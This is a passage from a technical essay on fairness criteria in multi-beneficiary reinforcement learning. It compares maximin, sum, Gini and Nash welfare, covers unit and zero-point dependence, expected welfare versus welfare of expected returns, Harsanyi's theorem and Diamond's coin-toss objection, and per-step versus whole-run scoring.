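Maximin needs only comparable levels. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) reviews the results that lead from this kind of information to maximin. If only levels are comparable, Arrow's conditions require society to judge each outcome by one person's level. If everyone must also be treated alike, that person is whoever holds a fixed position in the ranking from worst-off to best-off. Adding the mild requirement that the worse-off count for at least as much as the better-off makes this the lowest position, which gives maximin. If only differences are comparable, equal treatment leaves only the sum. So the comparisons a designer can make may determine her choice of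 function before she considers her moral views.

Roberts shows that knowing both levels and differences, but not the zero point, still limits the possible attitudes to inequality. Suppose that (10, 10) and (8, 14) are equally good. Halving all the numbers and adding 5 leaves (10, 10) unchanged and turns (8, 14) into (9, 12), so these two must also be equally good. In the same way, doubling and subtracting 10 gives (6, 18), and tripling and subtracting 20 gives (4, 22), which must both be as good as (10, 10). Society must therefore judge a large gap the same way as a small one when the losses and gains are in the same ratio. Gini welfare with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, for example, scores all of these outcomes at 10. Nash welfare also uses the zero point, so it can rank (8, 14) above (10, 10), by a product of 112 to 100, and (4, 22) below it, at 88.

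Nash welfare does compare people, although it seems not to, because it treats Ida at zero and Jon at zero as being in the same predicament. Adding 10 to Ida's numbers changed the choice because it moved her zero. Sen proved that numerical welfare without interpersonal comparisons does not escape Arrow's theorem, and Roberts explains why. Comparing the sizes of one person's gains takes at least three options, as in "her gain from x to y is twice her gain from y to z", but Arrow's independence condition lets the ranking of two options depend only on those two. A meaningful zero supplies the missing third point, so that "Ida has four times as much under B as under A" is a statement about two options.

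### How far the units can be wrong

Comparability comes in degrees. In an example of Sen's that Roberts quotes, we can readily accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans together lost. Sen proposed considering every scaling of the numbers that the evidence allows, and ranking one outcome above another only if it ranks higher under all of them.

A designer can apply this to A, B and C. Suppose that one of Ida's units is worth k of Jon's or Kim's. Moving from A to B gives Ida 3k more and the others 9 less in total, so the sum ranks A first as long as k is below 3. Maximin selects C only while k is below 1.25, then B until k reaches 8, and A after that. Someone who is confident that k is between 1/2 and 2 can therefore defend the sum's choice of A but not maximin's choice of C. Other numbers could reverse this, so the check is worth making case by case.

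One way to fix the units is to divide each person's values by the most that the agent could give her, so that everybody's best is 1. The outcomes become roughly (0.20, 1, 1), (0.80, 0.89, 0.60) and (1, 0.56, 0.25), and the sum, maximin and Nash welfare all select B. But if a fourth option is added, worth (50, 0, 0) in the original units, Ida's best becomes 50 and her other scores shrink to a tenth of their size. The sum then goes back to A and maximin to C, while Nash welfare still selects B. Neither the sum nor maximin selects the new option, yet adding it changes their choice among the old ones, which Arrow's independence condition is meant to prevent.

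This kind of scale also raises a moral problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one person who is content with cheap food and another who is satisfied only by caviar. Fairness probably does not require treating them as equally well off when each has what he wants. According to the encyclopedia, comparisons raise fewer moral problems when the numbers measure resources or what people are able to do, and are hardest to justify when they measure private feelings. A count of meals delivered is therefore easier to compare across people than a satisfaction score, although the same meal may matter more to one person than to another.

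### Penalties and the zero point

Engineers often write rewards as penalties. A traffic-light controller might receive −1 for every minute that a driver waits. The sum, maximin and Gini welfare work with negative returns, but the product does not. With two drivers, returns of −10 and −20 have a product of 200, while returns of −1 and −1 have a product of 1, so a controller that maximizes the product would learn to make people wait. With three drivers, the product is negative or zero, and waits of 0, 0 and 30 minutes (a product of 0) score higher than waits of 10 minutes each (a product of −1,000). The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so Fan and colleagues consider only policies whose accumulated rewards are never negative.

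Other welfare functions share this difficulty with Nash welfare. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, notes that if wellbeing can be positive or negative, requiring that rankings not change with the unit rules out some reasonable-looking ways of giving priority to the worse off, even when everyone's wellbeing is measured on the same ratio scale.

The obvious fix is to subtract each wait from some maximum, but the choice of maximum can change which outcome ranks higher. With a maximum of 30 minutes, waits of 5 and 25 minutes give a product of 125, while waits of 16 and 16 give 196, so the equal waits rank higher. With a maximum of 120 minutes, the products are 10,925 and 10,816, and the unequal waits rank higher because their total is lower. The larger the maximum, the more closely Nash welfare follows the plain sum. Taking reciprocals, so that a short wait becomes a high speed, is worse.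 The product of the reciprocals is higher for waits of 5 and 25 minutes than for 15 and 15, although the total wait is the same, so a function that satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle for speeds can violate it for minutes.

Nash's bargaining problem has a natural zero, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. In reinforcement learning, the counterpart is what a beneficiary would have without the agent, and a return that counts only what the agent delivers is already measured from this zero. Whether this is the right zero depends on what the designer wants to equalise. If Ida already has 10 from elsewhere and the others have nothing, the designer can correctly add 10 to her numbers to measure how she fares overall rather than what the agent gives her. Nash welfare then selects A.

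A subtler shift comes from the small constant that designers add to deal with zeros. Fan and colleagues put it inside the logarithm and maximise

Σᵢ ln(Rᵢ + λ), with λ > 0,

where Rᵢ is beneficiary i's accumulated reward. Without λ, multiplying Ida's rewards by ten adds ln 10 to the welfare of every outcome and changes nothing. With λ, this no longer holds exactly. Take λ = 1 and the original numbers, and B wins by a product of 585 to 420 for A. Divide Ida's numbers by ten, and A wins by 231 to 164. On the smaller scale, a constant of 1 is worth 10 of Ida's old units, so it works like the shift of 10 that moved Nash welfare to A before. The effect is negligible if λ is tiny compared with everyone's rewards, but designers add the constant precisely because some rewards may be near zero.

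The loss of scale invariance is harmless if λ has a unit. A designer can set λ to a tenth of a parcel for everyone and convert it along with the rewards whenever she changes the unit. Nebel, following a remark by Sen, makes a more general point of this kind. When all the numbers double, everyone may be twice as well off, or the unit may have been halved. Sen's invariance conditions do not distinguish these cases, so they require the same ranking in both. Nebel argues that one can reasonably reject this requirement, because a real improvement in people's lives, unlike a change of unit, may affect how much inequality matters. Engineers usually know which of the two has happened. But to fix one λ for everyone, they still need a unit that means the same for each person, which scale invariance was supposed to make unnecessary.

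### An argument that only Nash welfare will do

In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) use the insensitivity to units to argue for Nash welfare. They consider runs of fixed length and a fairness measure W, which assigns a number to each policy given everyone's reward functions. They require W to satisfy four conditions.

- *Pareto optimality.* This is strong Pareto, applied to the value vectors of policies.
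- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality.* Take two policies in one problem and two in another. If the ratio between the first policy's value and the second's is the same in both problems for each person, W ranks the two pairs in the same way.
- *Anonymity.* Exchanging the beneficiaries' reward functions does not change W.
- *Continuity.* If a policy lies between two others in the ranking, some blend of those two has exactly the same W as the one in between. The blend combines their occupancy measures, which record how often a policy is expected to visit each state and take each action there.

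They prove that if every state offers at least four actions, any measure that meets all four axioms is an increasing function of the product of the values, so it ranks policies exactly as Nash welfare does. Maximin fails Pareto optimality and independence, while Gini welfare with positive, strictly decreasing weights fails only independence. The result strictly applies only to positive values, since a ratio with a zero in the denominator is undefined.

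Mandal and Gan's argument depends mostly on the independence axiom, as their own counterexample to maximin shows. It compares two policies whose values per step are (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 3/8). Maximin prefers the first. Multiplying the second person's rewards by four changes the values to (1/2, 2) and (3/4, 3/2). The ratio between each person's two values is unchanged, but maximin now prefers the second policy, which violates the axiom. Yet if the second person really does get four times as much from everything, concern for the worst-off requires this reversal, because she is no longer the worse off of the two.

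For two people, the theorem has a short proof that does not use continuity. By anonymity and independence, (1, 2) and (2, 1) are equally good. Independence also allows multiplying the first person's numbers by 2 and the second's by 4, so (2, 8) and (4, 4) are equally good. The same steps show that any two outcomes with the same product are equally good, and by Pareto optimality, outcomes with higher products are better. If the axioms allow each person's numbers to be rescaled separately, a welfare function can depend only on proportional changes.

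Arrow's condition of the same name is much weaker. It requires the ranking of two options to depend only on how people fare under those two, and both maximin and Gini welfare satisfy it. Mandal and Gan's version adds that units cannot be compared between people, which is a substantive position with a long history. Narens and Luce (1983) quote the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw no way to compare the feelings of two minds, since one might be a thousand times more susceptible than the other.

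Anyone who accepts Jevons's view and a common zero has a strong reason to use Nash welfare. Suppose, however, that Ida's numbers count hours of relief, 1 under A, 4 under B and 5 under C. The axiom requires the same ranking whether the relief is from a mild headache or from agony. If an hour without agony is worth a thousand of the units used to measure Jon and Kim's benefits, the sum becomes highest under C, but Nash welfare is still highest under B. A designer who thinks severity should count must reject the axiom, and the theorem then gives her no reason to prefer Nash welfare.

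Refusing to compare scores between people is more plausible when the scores are star ratings, because customers may use the stars differently. Even then, whether the ratings are comparable is partly an empirical question. A working paper on *the comparability of subjective scales* identifies four assumptions behind comparing people's answers to happiness surveys, and argues that researchers can assess them even though nobody can observe another person's feelings directly.

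### What Nash welfare leaves each person

Mandal and Gan also prove that if some policy gives all n beneficiaries more than zero, the Nash policy gives each of them at least 1/n of what she gets under the maximin policy.

The proof shows more than that. Let V* be the value vector of the Nash policy and V that of any other policy, and mix a small share ε of the other policy into the Nash policy. The sum of the logarithms changes by about ε Σᵢ (Vᵢ − Vᵢ*)/Vᵢ*. The Nash policy is already the best, so this cannot be positive, and therefore

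V₁/V₁* + … + Vₙ/Vₙ* ≤ n.

None of these ratios is negative, so none can exceed n. This holds for every alternative policy, including the one that is best for Ida alone, so she gets at least 1/n of the most any policy could give her. The same is true for everyone else. The argument relies on mixing policies. It concerns expected values, so a single run may leave someone with less.

If the agent can randomise over A, B and C, the best mixture for Nash welfare is about 96% B and 4% A, with values of roughly (3.88, 8.04, 12.32). These are well above the guarantee of (1.67, 3, 6.67), but Mandal and Gan show that the bound can be nearly exact. In a two-person version of their example, one action yields (0.01, 0.01) and the other (0.0001, 1). Maximin always selects the first action, while Nash welfare selects each action half the time, which gives (0.00505, 0.505). Compared with maximin, the first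 person loses almost half her value so that the second can have about fifty times as much. With a hundred beneficiaries the guarantee falls to 1%, which is weak protection for the worst-off.

### People, goals and groups

The components of a reward vector can also be the goals of a single person. Fan and colleagues mention balancing speed against comfort in a self-driving car. The algorithms are the same as for several people, but the reasons for using them are different. Suppose a ride scores 8 for speed and 2 for comfort, and the car could change the scores to 6 and 4. If the scores belonged to two people, this would be a Pigou-Dalton transfer, and justice would be a reason to make it. That reason doesn't apply when both scores belong to one passenger, because nobody is worse off than anybody else, and a passenger who is about to miss a flight may prefer 9 and 1.

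Anonymity also loses its basis, because there is no reason for speed and comfort to count equally. Scale invariance becomes more attractive, because kilometres per hour and comfort points have no common unit. Without anonymity, Mandal and Gan's proof leads to a product in which each component has its own exponent, which the passenger's preferences can set. A nonlinear function may still be right for her if she finds extra speed less and less valuable, but the justification is then her preferences. Similarly, the simulation with gold, gems and swords tests whether an agent can balance goals, not whether it is fair to anyone.

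Some goals represent people's interests, such as a reservoir's goals of generating electricity and supplying irrigation. These matter to different households to different degrees, and a farmer needs both, so equalising the rewards for the two goals need not make the households more equal. To treat the households fairly, a designer has to work out how much each one benefits from the two combined and apply the welfare function to those benefits.

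A similar gap appears when a component is the average of a group. Suppose that the north and the south have two residents each, and that two policies both give each southerner 5. The first policy gives the northerners 1 and 9, and the second gives them 4 each. The first is better under maximin over group averages, by 5 to 4, but the second is better under maximin over individuals, by 4 to 1.

Transfers between groups can even take from a poorer person and give to a richer one. If two northerners have 2 and 14 and two southerners have 5 each, the north averages 8 and the south 5. Taking one unit from the northerner with 2 and giving it to a southerner narrows the gap between the averages from 3 to 2. This transfer satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle for groups, although it takes from the poorest of the four people.

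Recording each group's total reward instead of its average makes large groups look better off, which can change what the sum and maximin select. It doesn't change what Nash welfare selects, because each group's total is its average times a fixed number. But Nash welfare over groups gives a 1% gain the same weight whether the group has ten members or ten thousand, whereas Nash welfare over individuals would give the larger group's gain a thousand times the weight.

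If the designer has data on individuals, she can apply a welfare function inside each group before comparing the groups. With the geometric mean at both stages, the policy that gives the northerners 1 and 9 scores 3.87, and the one that gives them 4 and 4 scores 4.47. With plain averages inside the groups and the geometric mean across them, the scores are 5 and 4.47, because inequality within the north no longer lowers the score.

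## Fair chances or fair results

The same agent in the same environment can produce a different return vector G each time it runs, so a designer has to decide whether to apply the welfare function W before or after averaging over runs. Averaging first gives the value vector E(G), and applying W to it gives W(E(G)), the *welfare of expected returns*. Applying W to each run's return vector and then averaging the scores gives E(W(G)), the *expected welfare*. Reinforcement-learning researchers call these two criteria scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR), respectively. Economists have disputed the same choice since the 1960s, because it bears on whether fairness is about people's chances or about what they end up with.

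### Averaging before or after

If the welfare function is concave, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected returns. If a policy leads to the return vector u with probability q and to v otherwise, its value vector is the blend qu + (1 − q)v, and by concavity

W(qu + (1 − q)v) ≥ qW(u) + (1 − q)W(v).

The left side is the welfare of expected returns, and the right side is expected welfare. The inequality extends to any number of outcomes, because we can blend two of them, blend the result with a third, and so on. This is Jensen's inequality, and it applies to maximin, Nash welfare, the power means and Gini welfare because they are all concave.

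A weighted sum gives the same score whether it is applied to the expected returns or averaged over the actual returns. With a function that favours extremes, the average over actual returns is at least as high. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, score outcomes by the sum of their squared components. They compare a steady lottery, which yields (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, with a long shot that yields (1, 3) nine times in ten and (10, 2) otherwise. Scoring the expected returns gives 18 for the steady lottery and 12.02 for the long shot. Averaging the scores of the actual returns gives 19 for the steady lottery and 19.4 for the long shot, which reverses the ranking.

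In an example from Fan and colleagues, one policy is a coin flip that leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. Another always leads to (0.5 − ε, 0.5 − ε), where ε is small. With ε = 0.01, this sure policy gives each person 0.49, so its Nash welfare is 0.49 whether it is computed from expected returns or averaged over runs. The coin flip has the value vector (0.5, 0.5), so its Nash welfare of expected returns is 0.5, and it ranks higher by that measure. But every run of the coin flip leaves one person with nothing, so its expected Nash welfare is 0, and the sure policy ranks higher even though both people expect less from it.

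### When tossing a coin is the best policy

With a single reward, randomising can't beat the best deterministic policy, because the value of a mixture lies between the values of the policies in it. But a concave function of two values can be highest at a mixture. Cousins and colleagues show this with a two-armed bandit in which one arm (action) gives two beneficiaries rewards of (1, 0), the other gives (0, 1), and welfare is the smaller of the beneficiaries' values. If the agent pulls the first arm with probability q at every step, the values are q/(1 − γ) and (1 − q)/(1 − γ), and the smaller of these is highest when q is 1/2. At γ = 0.9, that policy has values of (5, 5) and a welfare of 5, while always pulling the same arm gives values of (10, 0) or (0, 10) and a welfare of 0.

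Policy iteration, a standard planning method, fails even on this tiny problem. It picks the action that would be best now if the old policy were followed afterwards. If the old policy always favours the first beneficiary, the future is worth (9, 0), so the best action now is to favour the second, which gives (9, 1). Policy iteration then favours the second beneficiary at every step, and in the next round it switches back to the first.

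Cousins and colleagues then add a third arm that gives a reward of (2/3, 2/3), and the best policy is now to pull it every time. Neither beneficiary would choose this arm for herself, so alternating between their favourite policies would never include it. If the third arm gave (0.4, 0.4) instead, mixing the other two equally would still be best under the welfare of expected returns. Randomising is therefore useful only where the environment doesn't offer a good compromise.

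The value vector (5, 5) also does not show how the agent arrives at it. Three policies for the two-armed bandit have almost the same Nash welfare of expected returns, but one of them is terrible in every run.

| Policy, with γ = 0.9 | Value vector | Nash welfare of expected returns | Expected Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss at the start decides the arm for good | (5, 5) | 5.00 | 0 |
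| A new coin toss at every step | (5, 5) | 5.00 | about 4.86 |
| Strict alternation | (5.26, 4.74) | 4.99 | 4.99 |

Siddique and colleagues proved in 2020 that some stationary policy always maximises the Gini welfare of expected returns, although it may have to randomise. To maximise expected welfare, an agent may need to remember the run so far, but with that memory it never has to randomise. The expected welfare of a mixture of policies is the weighted average of their expected welfares, so the best policy in the mixture does at least as well as the mixture itself.

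### One good and two people

Sometimes an agent can neither alternate between people nor find a compromise. Suppose it has one indivisible good, such as the last seat in a clinic's van, and Ida and Jon need it equally. The agent can give the seat to Ida or toss a coin.

Expected welfare is the same whether a fair coin toss decides between (1, 0) and (0, 1) or one of them is chosen outright. Any anonymous welfare function, however averse to inequality, gives both outcomes the same welfare, so an even chance of each has that welfare too. The welfare of expected returns is higher for the toss, because its expected returns are (0.5, 0.5), which have higher welfare than (1, 0) under maximin, Nash welfare and any Gini function with decreasing weights.

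The economist Peter Diamond used an example of this kind in 1967 to object to Harsanyi's defence of utilitarianism. Epstein and Segal restate it and side with Diamond in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992). Many people would think the coin toss strictly better because it gives both claimants a fair chance. Epstein and Segal also describe the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat in 1841. Judge Baldwin held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because a lottery protects people from "partiality and oppression".

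The judge's second reason applies to software too. Code often breaks ties by taking the first item on a list. Breaking them another way would not raise expected welfare, so an agent that maximises expected welfare may give the seat to Ida every time.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Diamond's target was a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns lotteries over outcomes and has three premises.

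1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
2. Society also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function of its own.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too. This is the Pareto principle applied to people's expectations.

The premises imply that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. All the weights are positive if the third premise also requires society to rank a lottery higher when somebody gains from it and nobody loses. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired.

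With two people the argument is short. Let x and y be numbers between 0 and 1, and let W be society's utility, with W(0, 0) = 0. Compare an even chance of (x, y) or (0, 0) with an even chance of (x, 0) or (0, y). Ida expects x/2 from both lotteries and Jon expects y/2 from both, so neither of them minds which one society picks. By the third premise society doesn't mind either, and by the second this means that

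W(x, y) = W(x, 0) + W(0, y).

Ida is also indifferent between getting x for certain and getting 1 with probability x. The same reasoning gives W(x, 0) = xW(1, 0) for Ida and W(0, y) = yW(0, 1) for Jon. So W(x, y) = ax + by, where a = W(1, 0) and b = W(0, 1). Anonymity makes a and b equal.

The theorem leaves three options, and the plans below separate them.

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected sum | Nash welfare of expected returns | Expected Nash welfare |
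|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida gets the good | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for it | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both get one or neither does | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The sum satisfies all the premises and gives the plans the same value. The welfare of expected returns satisfies the Pareto principle, since it depends only on each person's expected return. But it ranks the coin toss above both of its possible outcomes, which no expected utility can do. Expected welfare satisfies the second premise by construction. It violates the third because it ranks "both or neither" above the coin toss, although Ida and Jon each have a half chance of the good under both plans. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) write that someone who wants more equality than Harsanyi allows must choose between irrationality and paternalism.

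The individual premise is also open to doubt. People often violate expected utility theory, and Epstein and Segal add that this can be reasonable when people have to make plans before a lottery is drawn. Their example is a military draft. Similarly, a customer with an even chance of a delivery tomorrow can't decide whether to go to the shops. Her expected return counts this chance as half a delivery, but it may be worth less than that to her.

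*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* points out that the theorem may not support utilitarianism at all unless its utility numbers are connected to wellbeing. Suppose everyone's attitude to risk follows the square root of their wellbeing, so that an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth as much to them as a certain 25. The theorem then implies that society should add up the square roots, which gives the worse off the same priority as the power mean with p = 1/2. But the amount of priority depends on how cautious people are about their own lives, so a designer who wants more priority than this still has to give up one of the theorem's premises.

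The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that it does not extend to people who disagree about them. Suppose a coin toss gives the good to Ida on heads and to Jon on tails. If Ida thinks heads is 80% likely and Jon thinks tails is 80% likely, both would choose the toss over a certain 0.6 each, although at most one of them is right. A learning agent avoids this problem by using its own probability estimates for everyone, so the expectation it calculates for Ida is its own forecast, which she may not share.

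### Better on average and worse in every case

The most serious objection to the welfare of expected returns is that it can favor a choice that is certain to lower actual welfare, as measured by the same function. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) gives the example of a change in the climate that will help either the high latitudes or the low ones and hurt the other, with nobody knowing which. Suppose two regions have 5 each today, and the change will leave one with 9.5 and the other with 1, with each region equally likely to gain. Both regions expect 5.25, so the Nash welfare of expected returns rises from 5 to 5.25, but the actual Nash welfare will fall to 3.08 whichever region gains.

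Fleurbaey asks us to imagine an adviser who shares our view of final outcomes and knows which scenario will happen. In either scenario, she would tell us to avoid the change. We can work out her advice without knowing which scenario will happen, so it seems perverse to ignore it. More generally, if one policy leads to a better outcome than another in every scenario, a sensible criterion should rank it higher. Expected welfare always meets this condition.

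Diamond's case is harder to dismiss in this way, because the adviser would only say that the coin toss makes no difference to the result. Defenders of the toss agree, but reply that the result isn't all that matters. They then have to explain why, if before the toss an even chance was better than giving Ida the seat, they shouldn't toss again now that she has won, and so on forever.

Epstein and Segal answer that Ida and Jon no longer have equal claims, since Jon has already had his chance. Their example has two people, one indivisible unit of health worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. Welfare is the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so each has an expected utility of 7 and welfare is 49.

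Suppose the first person wins the toss. If society now applies the product only to the remaining choices, keeping to the plan scores 12 × 2 = 24, and giving both units of money to the loser scores 10 × 3 = 30. It would therefore abandon a plan that it had good reasons to adopt. If it also counts what each person would have had if the coin had landed the other way, it keeps to the plan, because the expectations are still 7 and 7, with a product of 49, while the change would make them 6 and 7.5, with a product of 45. To do this, the agent must remember outcomes that were possible but did not happen.

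Harsanyi (1975), in a passage of *Nonlinear social welfare functions* that Epstein and Segal quote, also objected that talents and circumstances already come from a natural lottery, and he saw no reason why a lottery run by officials should be any fairer. Few people would think it an improvement to redistribute everybody's genes at random. Epstein and Segal accept this. Their axiom favours a lottery only when society is indifferent between the options, and if everyone has already had an equal chance in the natural lottery, another draw may make things worse. This protects the model from Harsanyi's example, but the model doesn't specify when to start counting chances, and starting at birth gives many more occasions for lotteries than starting earlier.

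Epstein and Segal's theorem is narrower than the general idea of fair chances. They keep the Pareto principle and require that if two lotteries are equally good, a mixture of two thirds and one third is as good as the reverse mixture. With a preference for even randomisation and a continuity condition, this implies that welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. Nash welfare, the product of those utilities, is quadratic for two people but not for three. For instance, (1, 1, 8) and (2, 2, 2) have the same product, but a mixture of two thirds of the first and one third of the second has a product of 10.67, while the reverse mixture has a product of 11.11. So a designer who uses Nash welfare for more than two people can't rely on the theorem to justify it.

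Fleurbaey answers Diamond differently. If it matters that people had a fair chance, then (1, 0) after a lottery is better than (1, 0) without one, but the returns don't record the difference. Adding 0.1 to both people's returns for having had a fair draw changes the results of the toss to (1.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.1), and raises expected Nash welfare from 0 to 0.33. Expected welfare now ranks the toss above giving Ida the seat without one. In reinforcement learning, rewards depend on states and actions, so the draw has to be an action that the agent takes in the environment. If the policy randomises privately, the reward can't depend on whether there was a draw. Someone also has to choose how much a fair chance is worth, which is 0.1 in this example.

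### Overruling everyone concerned

Expected welfare has the opposite weakness, because it can reject a policy that everyone prefers. In the example of Fan and colleagues, Ida and Jon would each choose the coin flip based on their own expected returns, which are 0.5 from the flip and 0.49 from the sure policy. The agent chooses the sure policy anyway. Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico have defended criteria of this kind. Fleurbaey reports that violating the Pareto principle is usually justified on the grounds that people's expected utilities don't reflect the inequality a gamble will produce. According to *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025), Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve go further and argue that the agreement that matters is the one people would reach once the uncertainty is gone. Ida and Jon would no longer agree after the coin landed, because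 one of them would have nothing and could have had 0.49.

This defence appeals to inequality, so it should not apply where there is none. Suppose a gamble gives everyone 1 or everyone 9 with equal probability, and the alternative gives everyone 4 for certain. Each person's expected outcome from the gamble is 5, and everyone ends up equal whatever happens. But a designer who maximises the expected sum of logarithms will reject the gamble, because it scores the same as a certain 3 each. Fleurbaey finds this violation of the Pareto principle extreme and hard to justify. Otsuka and Voorhoeve make a similar objection to the Priority View, that a person may reasonably take a risk for her own benefit.

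The geometric mean doesn't have this problem. Its expected value is 5 for the gamble and 4 for the certain outcome, so it ranks the gamble higher, as everyone would want. The geometric mean ranks fixed outcomes exactly as the sum of logarithms does, but the two are different objectives under expected welfare.

Fleurbaey shows that this is more than a lucky feature of one formula. He asks for three things:

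- If one policy's outcome is better than another's whatever happens, the policy is better.
- If everyone always shares the same fate, society follows their common expectation.
- If there is no risk and everyone gains, the outcome is better.

By the first condition, replacing each possible outcome of a risky policy with an equal distribution that is just as good shouldn't change how good the policy is. Everyone then shares the same fate, so the second condition ranks policies by the expected level of these equal distributions. The welfare function must therefore measure an outcome by the level that would be equally good if everyone had it. Maximin, the power means and normalised Gini welfare do this, but the sum of logarithms does not.

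Some people reject the second condition because they think a risk that could ruin everyone at once is especially bad. Fleurbaey suspects they are really worried about later generations, whom the calculation should include as beneficiaries anyway.

His criterion also has a drawback, because people unaffected by a choice can influence it. Suppose that only Ida is affected by a choice between the gamble on 1 or 9 and a certain 4. If she is the only beneficiary, the gamble is better, with an expected value of 5. If there is also a bystander who has 4 whatever happens, the expected geometric mean is 4 for both options. With two such bystanders, it is 3.88 for the gamble and 4 for the certain option, so the gamble is worse. Fleurbaey gives the example of past generations, whose welfare would have to count in decisions that can no longer affect them. Similarly, adding satisfied customers to a delivery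 agent's database could make the agent more cautious on Ida's behalf.

A designer could also average the two criteria. In the table of plans for Ida and Jon, the average is 0 for handing over the good, 0.25 for tossing a coin and 0.5 for "both or neither". Most people would probably rank the plans the same way. Fleurbaey objects that the average combines the drawbacks of both criteria.

### Many runs or one

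Fan and colleagues maximise expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run and its results even out only on average. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) cite that line of work in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, but argue that expected welfare cannot ensure fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear. They say the right target is the welfare of expected returns, which Siddique's group had used in 2020.

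Nonlinearity explains why the criteria differ, but it can't show which of them is fair, and in the coin-flip example it is expected welfare that rules out the lopsided runs. There is a better argument for the position of Siddique and colleagues, which is the clinic van. Expected welfare allows an agent to give Ida the seat every day, and after a hundred days she has had a hundred rides and Jon has had none. The welfare of expected returns rules this out. (Their 2026 method also makes the agent's choices depend on the rewards so far in the run, which expected welfare calls for and the welfare of expected returns doesn't.)

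As a rule of thumb, Hayes and colleagues suggest using the welfare of expected returns when people's benefit comes from many executions of a policy, and expected welfare when it comes from one. In their power plant example, if the law limits emissions over a year, good days can offset bad ones, so the average matters. If the plant instead pays a fine for every day above a limit, each day has to be judged separately. Expected welfare also suits a patient choosing a treatment, since she will get one outcome and not the average.

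The ranking of policies by expected welfare can depend on how long a run the designer chooses. Suppose an agent tosses a coin every day for a hundred days to decide whether Ida or Jon gets that day's good. There is a 96% chance that each will get at least 40. If a run is one day, expected Nash welfare is 0 for the coin toss and 0.49 for the sure policy that gives them 0.49 each. If a run is the whole hundred days, without discounting, it is about 49.75 for the coin tosses and 49 for the sure policy, so the ranking reverses. The Nash welfare of expected returns is 50 for the tosses, so the two criteria nearly agree over the longer run. A designer who can't decide between them may be able to avoid the choice by making the run as long as the period over which people compare what they got.

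Repetition justifies using the welfare of expected returns only if later benefits make up for earlier losses. Two parcels on Tuesday may make up for none on Monday, but two doses of insulin on Tuesday do not make up for a missed dose on Monday. When later benefits can't compensate, expected welfare over short runs is the safer choice. The agent must also serve the same people each time. If it serves two new patients every day, "beneficiary 1" is a different person each day, and an average over a hundred days doesn't describe how any patient was treated. The only defense of the welfare of expected returns in that case is Diamond's argument that the patient who loses the toss was owed a chance of winning it.

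## Fairness at each moment or over a whole history

A designer also has to choose whether the welfare function scores the rewards at each step or what each person receives over the whole run. In the first case, the agent maximises the sum of the scores.

### Scoring steps or scoring totals

Suppose that an undiscounted run has two steps, and that the welfare function is maximin. The pairs below show what Ida and Jon get.

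| Policy | Sum of per-step maximin | Maximin of totals |
|---|---|---|
| Take turns: (1, 0), then (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise: (0.4, 0.4) twice | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always Ida: (1, 0) twice | 0 | 0 |

Taking turns scores best when welfare is computed on totals, while the compromise scores best when it is computed at each step. Taking turns also gets the same per-step score as always serving Ida. Every anonymous welfare function has this problem, because it gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same welfare. For example, if a van carries one parcel at a time, an agent that maximises per-step welfare may take every parcel to the north.

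Mertens and colleagues call the per-step criterion *returns of scalarised rewards* (RSR). They arrange the criteria by timescale, with RSR for immediate effects, expected welfare for a single run and the welfare of expected returns for many runs. For maximin, the power means and Gini welfare, the three scores of any policy always come in the same order:

E( Σₜ γᵗ W(rₜ) ) ≤ E( W(G) ) ≤ W( E(G) ).

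The first inequality holds because these functions are concave and double when everyone's rewards double, so the welfare of a sum of vectors is at least the sum of their welfares. The second is Jensen's inequality, from the previous section. A policy with a high per-step score therefore scores at least as high on the other two criteria, but a designer who insists on per-step fairness may miss policies with much better totals.

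Per-step welfare is attractive because the score W(rₜ) is a single reward, so any standard algorithm can maximise its sum. Siddique and colleagues mention earlier work on conserving sea otters and the abalone they eat, where the reward at each step was the lower of the two species' scores. This is sensible for wildlife because plentiful otters in one decade don't make up for abalone dying out in the decade before.

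Sometimes more than one timescale matters. Mertens and colleagues imagine three workers who share three tasks involving toxic substances for 30 days. A worker's daily dose is the toxicity of her task (70, 25 or 10) multiplied by one minus her skill (0.75, 0.6 or 0.2), plus some noise. Safety drops steeply around a dose of 25 per day or 400 per month. If the most skilled worker always takes the most toxic task and the least skilled takes the least toxic, their daily doses are about 17.5, 10 and 8. All three are safe each day, but the most skilled worker accumulates about 525 in a month, well above 400.

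An agent trained on per-step scores kept workers on the tasks that matched their skills. One trained on expected welfare rotated workers among the tasks, which kept everyone's monthly total near 400 but sometimes broke the daily limit. One trained on the welfare of expected returns rotated the two more skilled workers and often gave the least skilled one the worst task. When the researchers multiplied the three scores, the agent gave that worker the worst task even more often.

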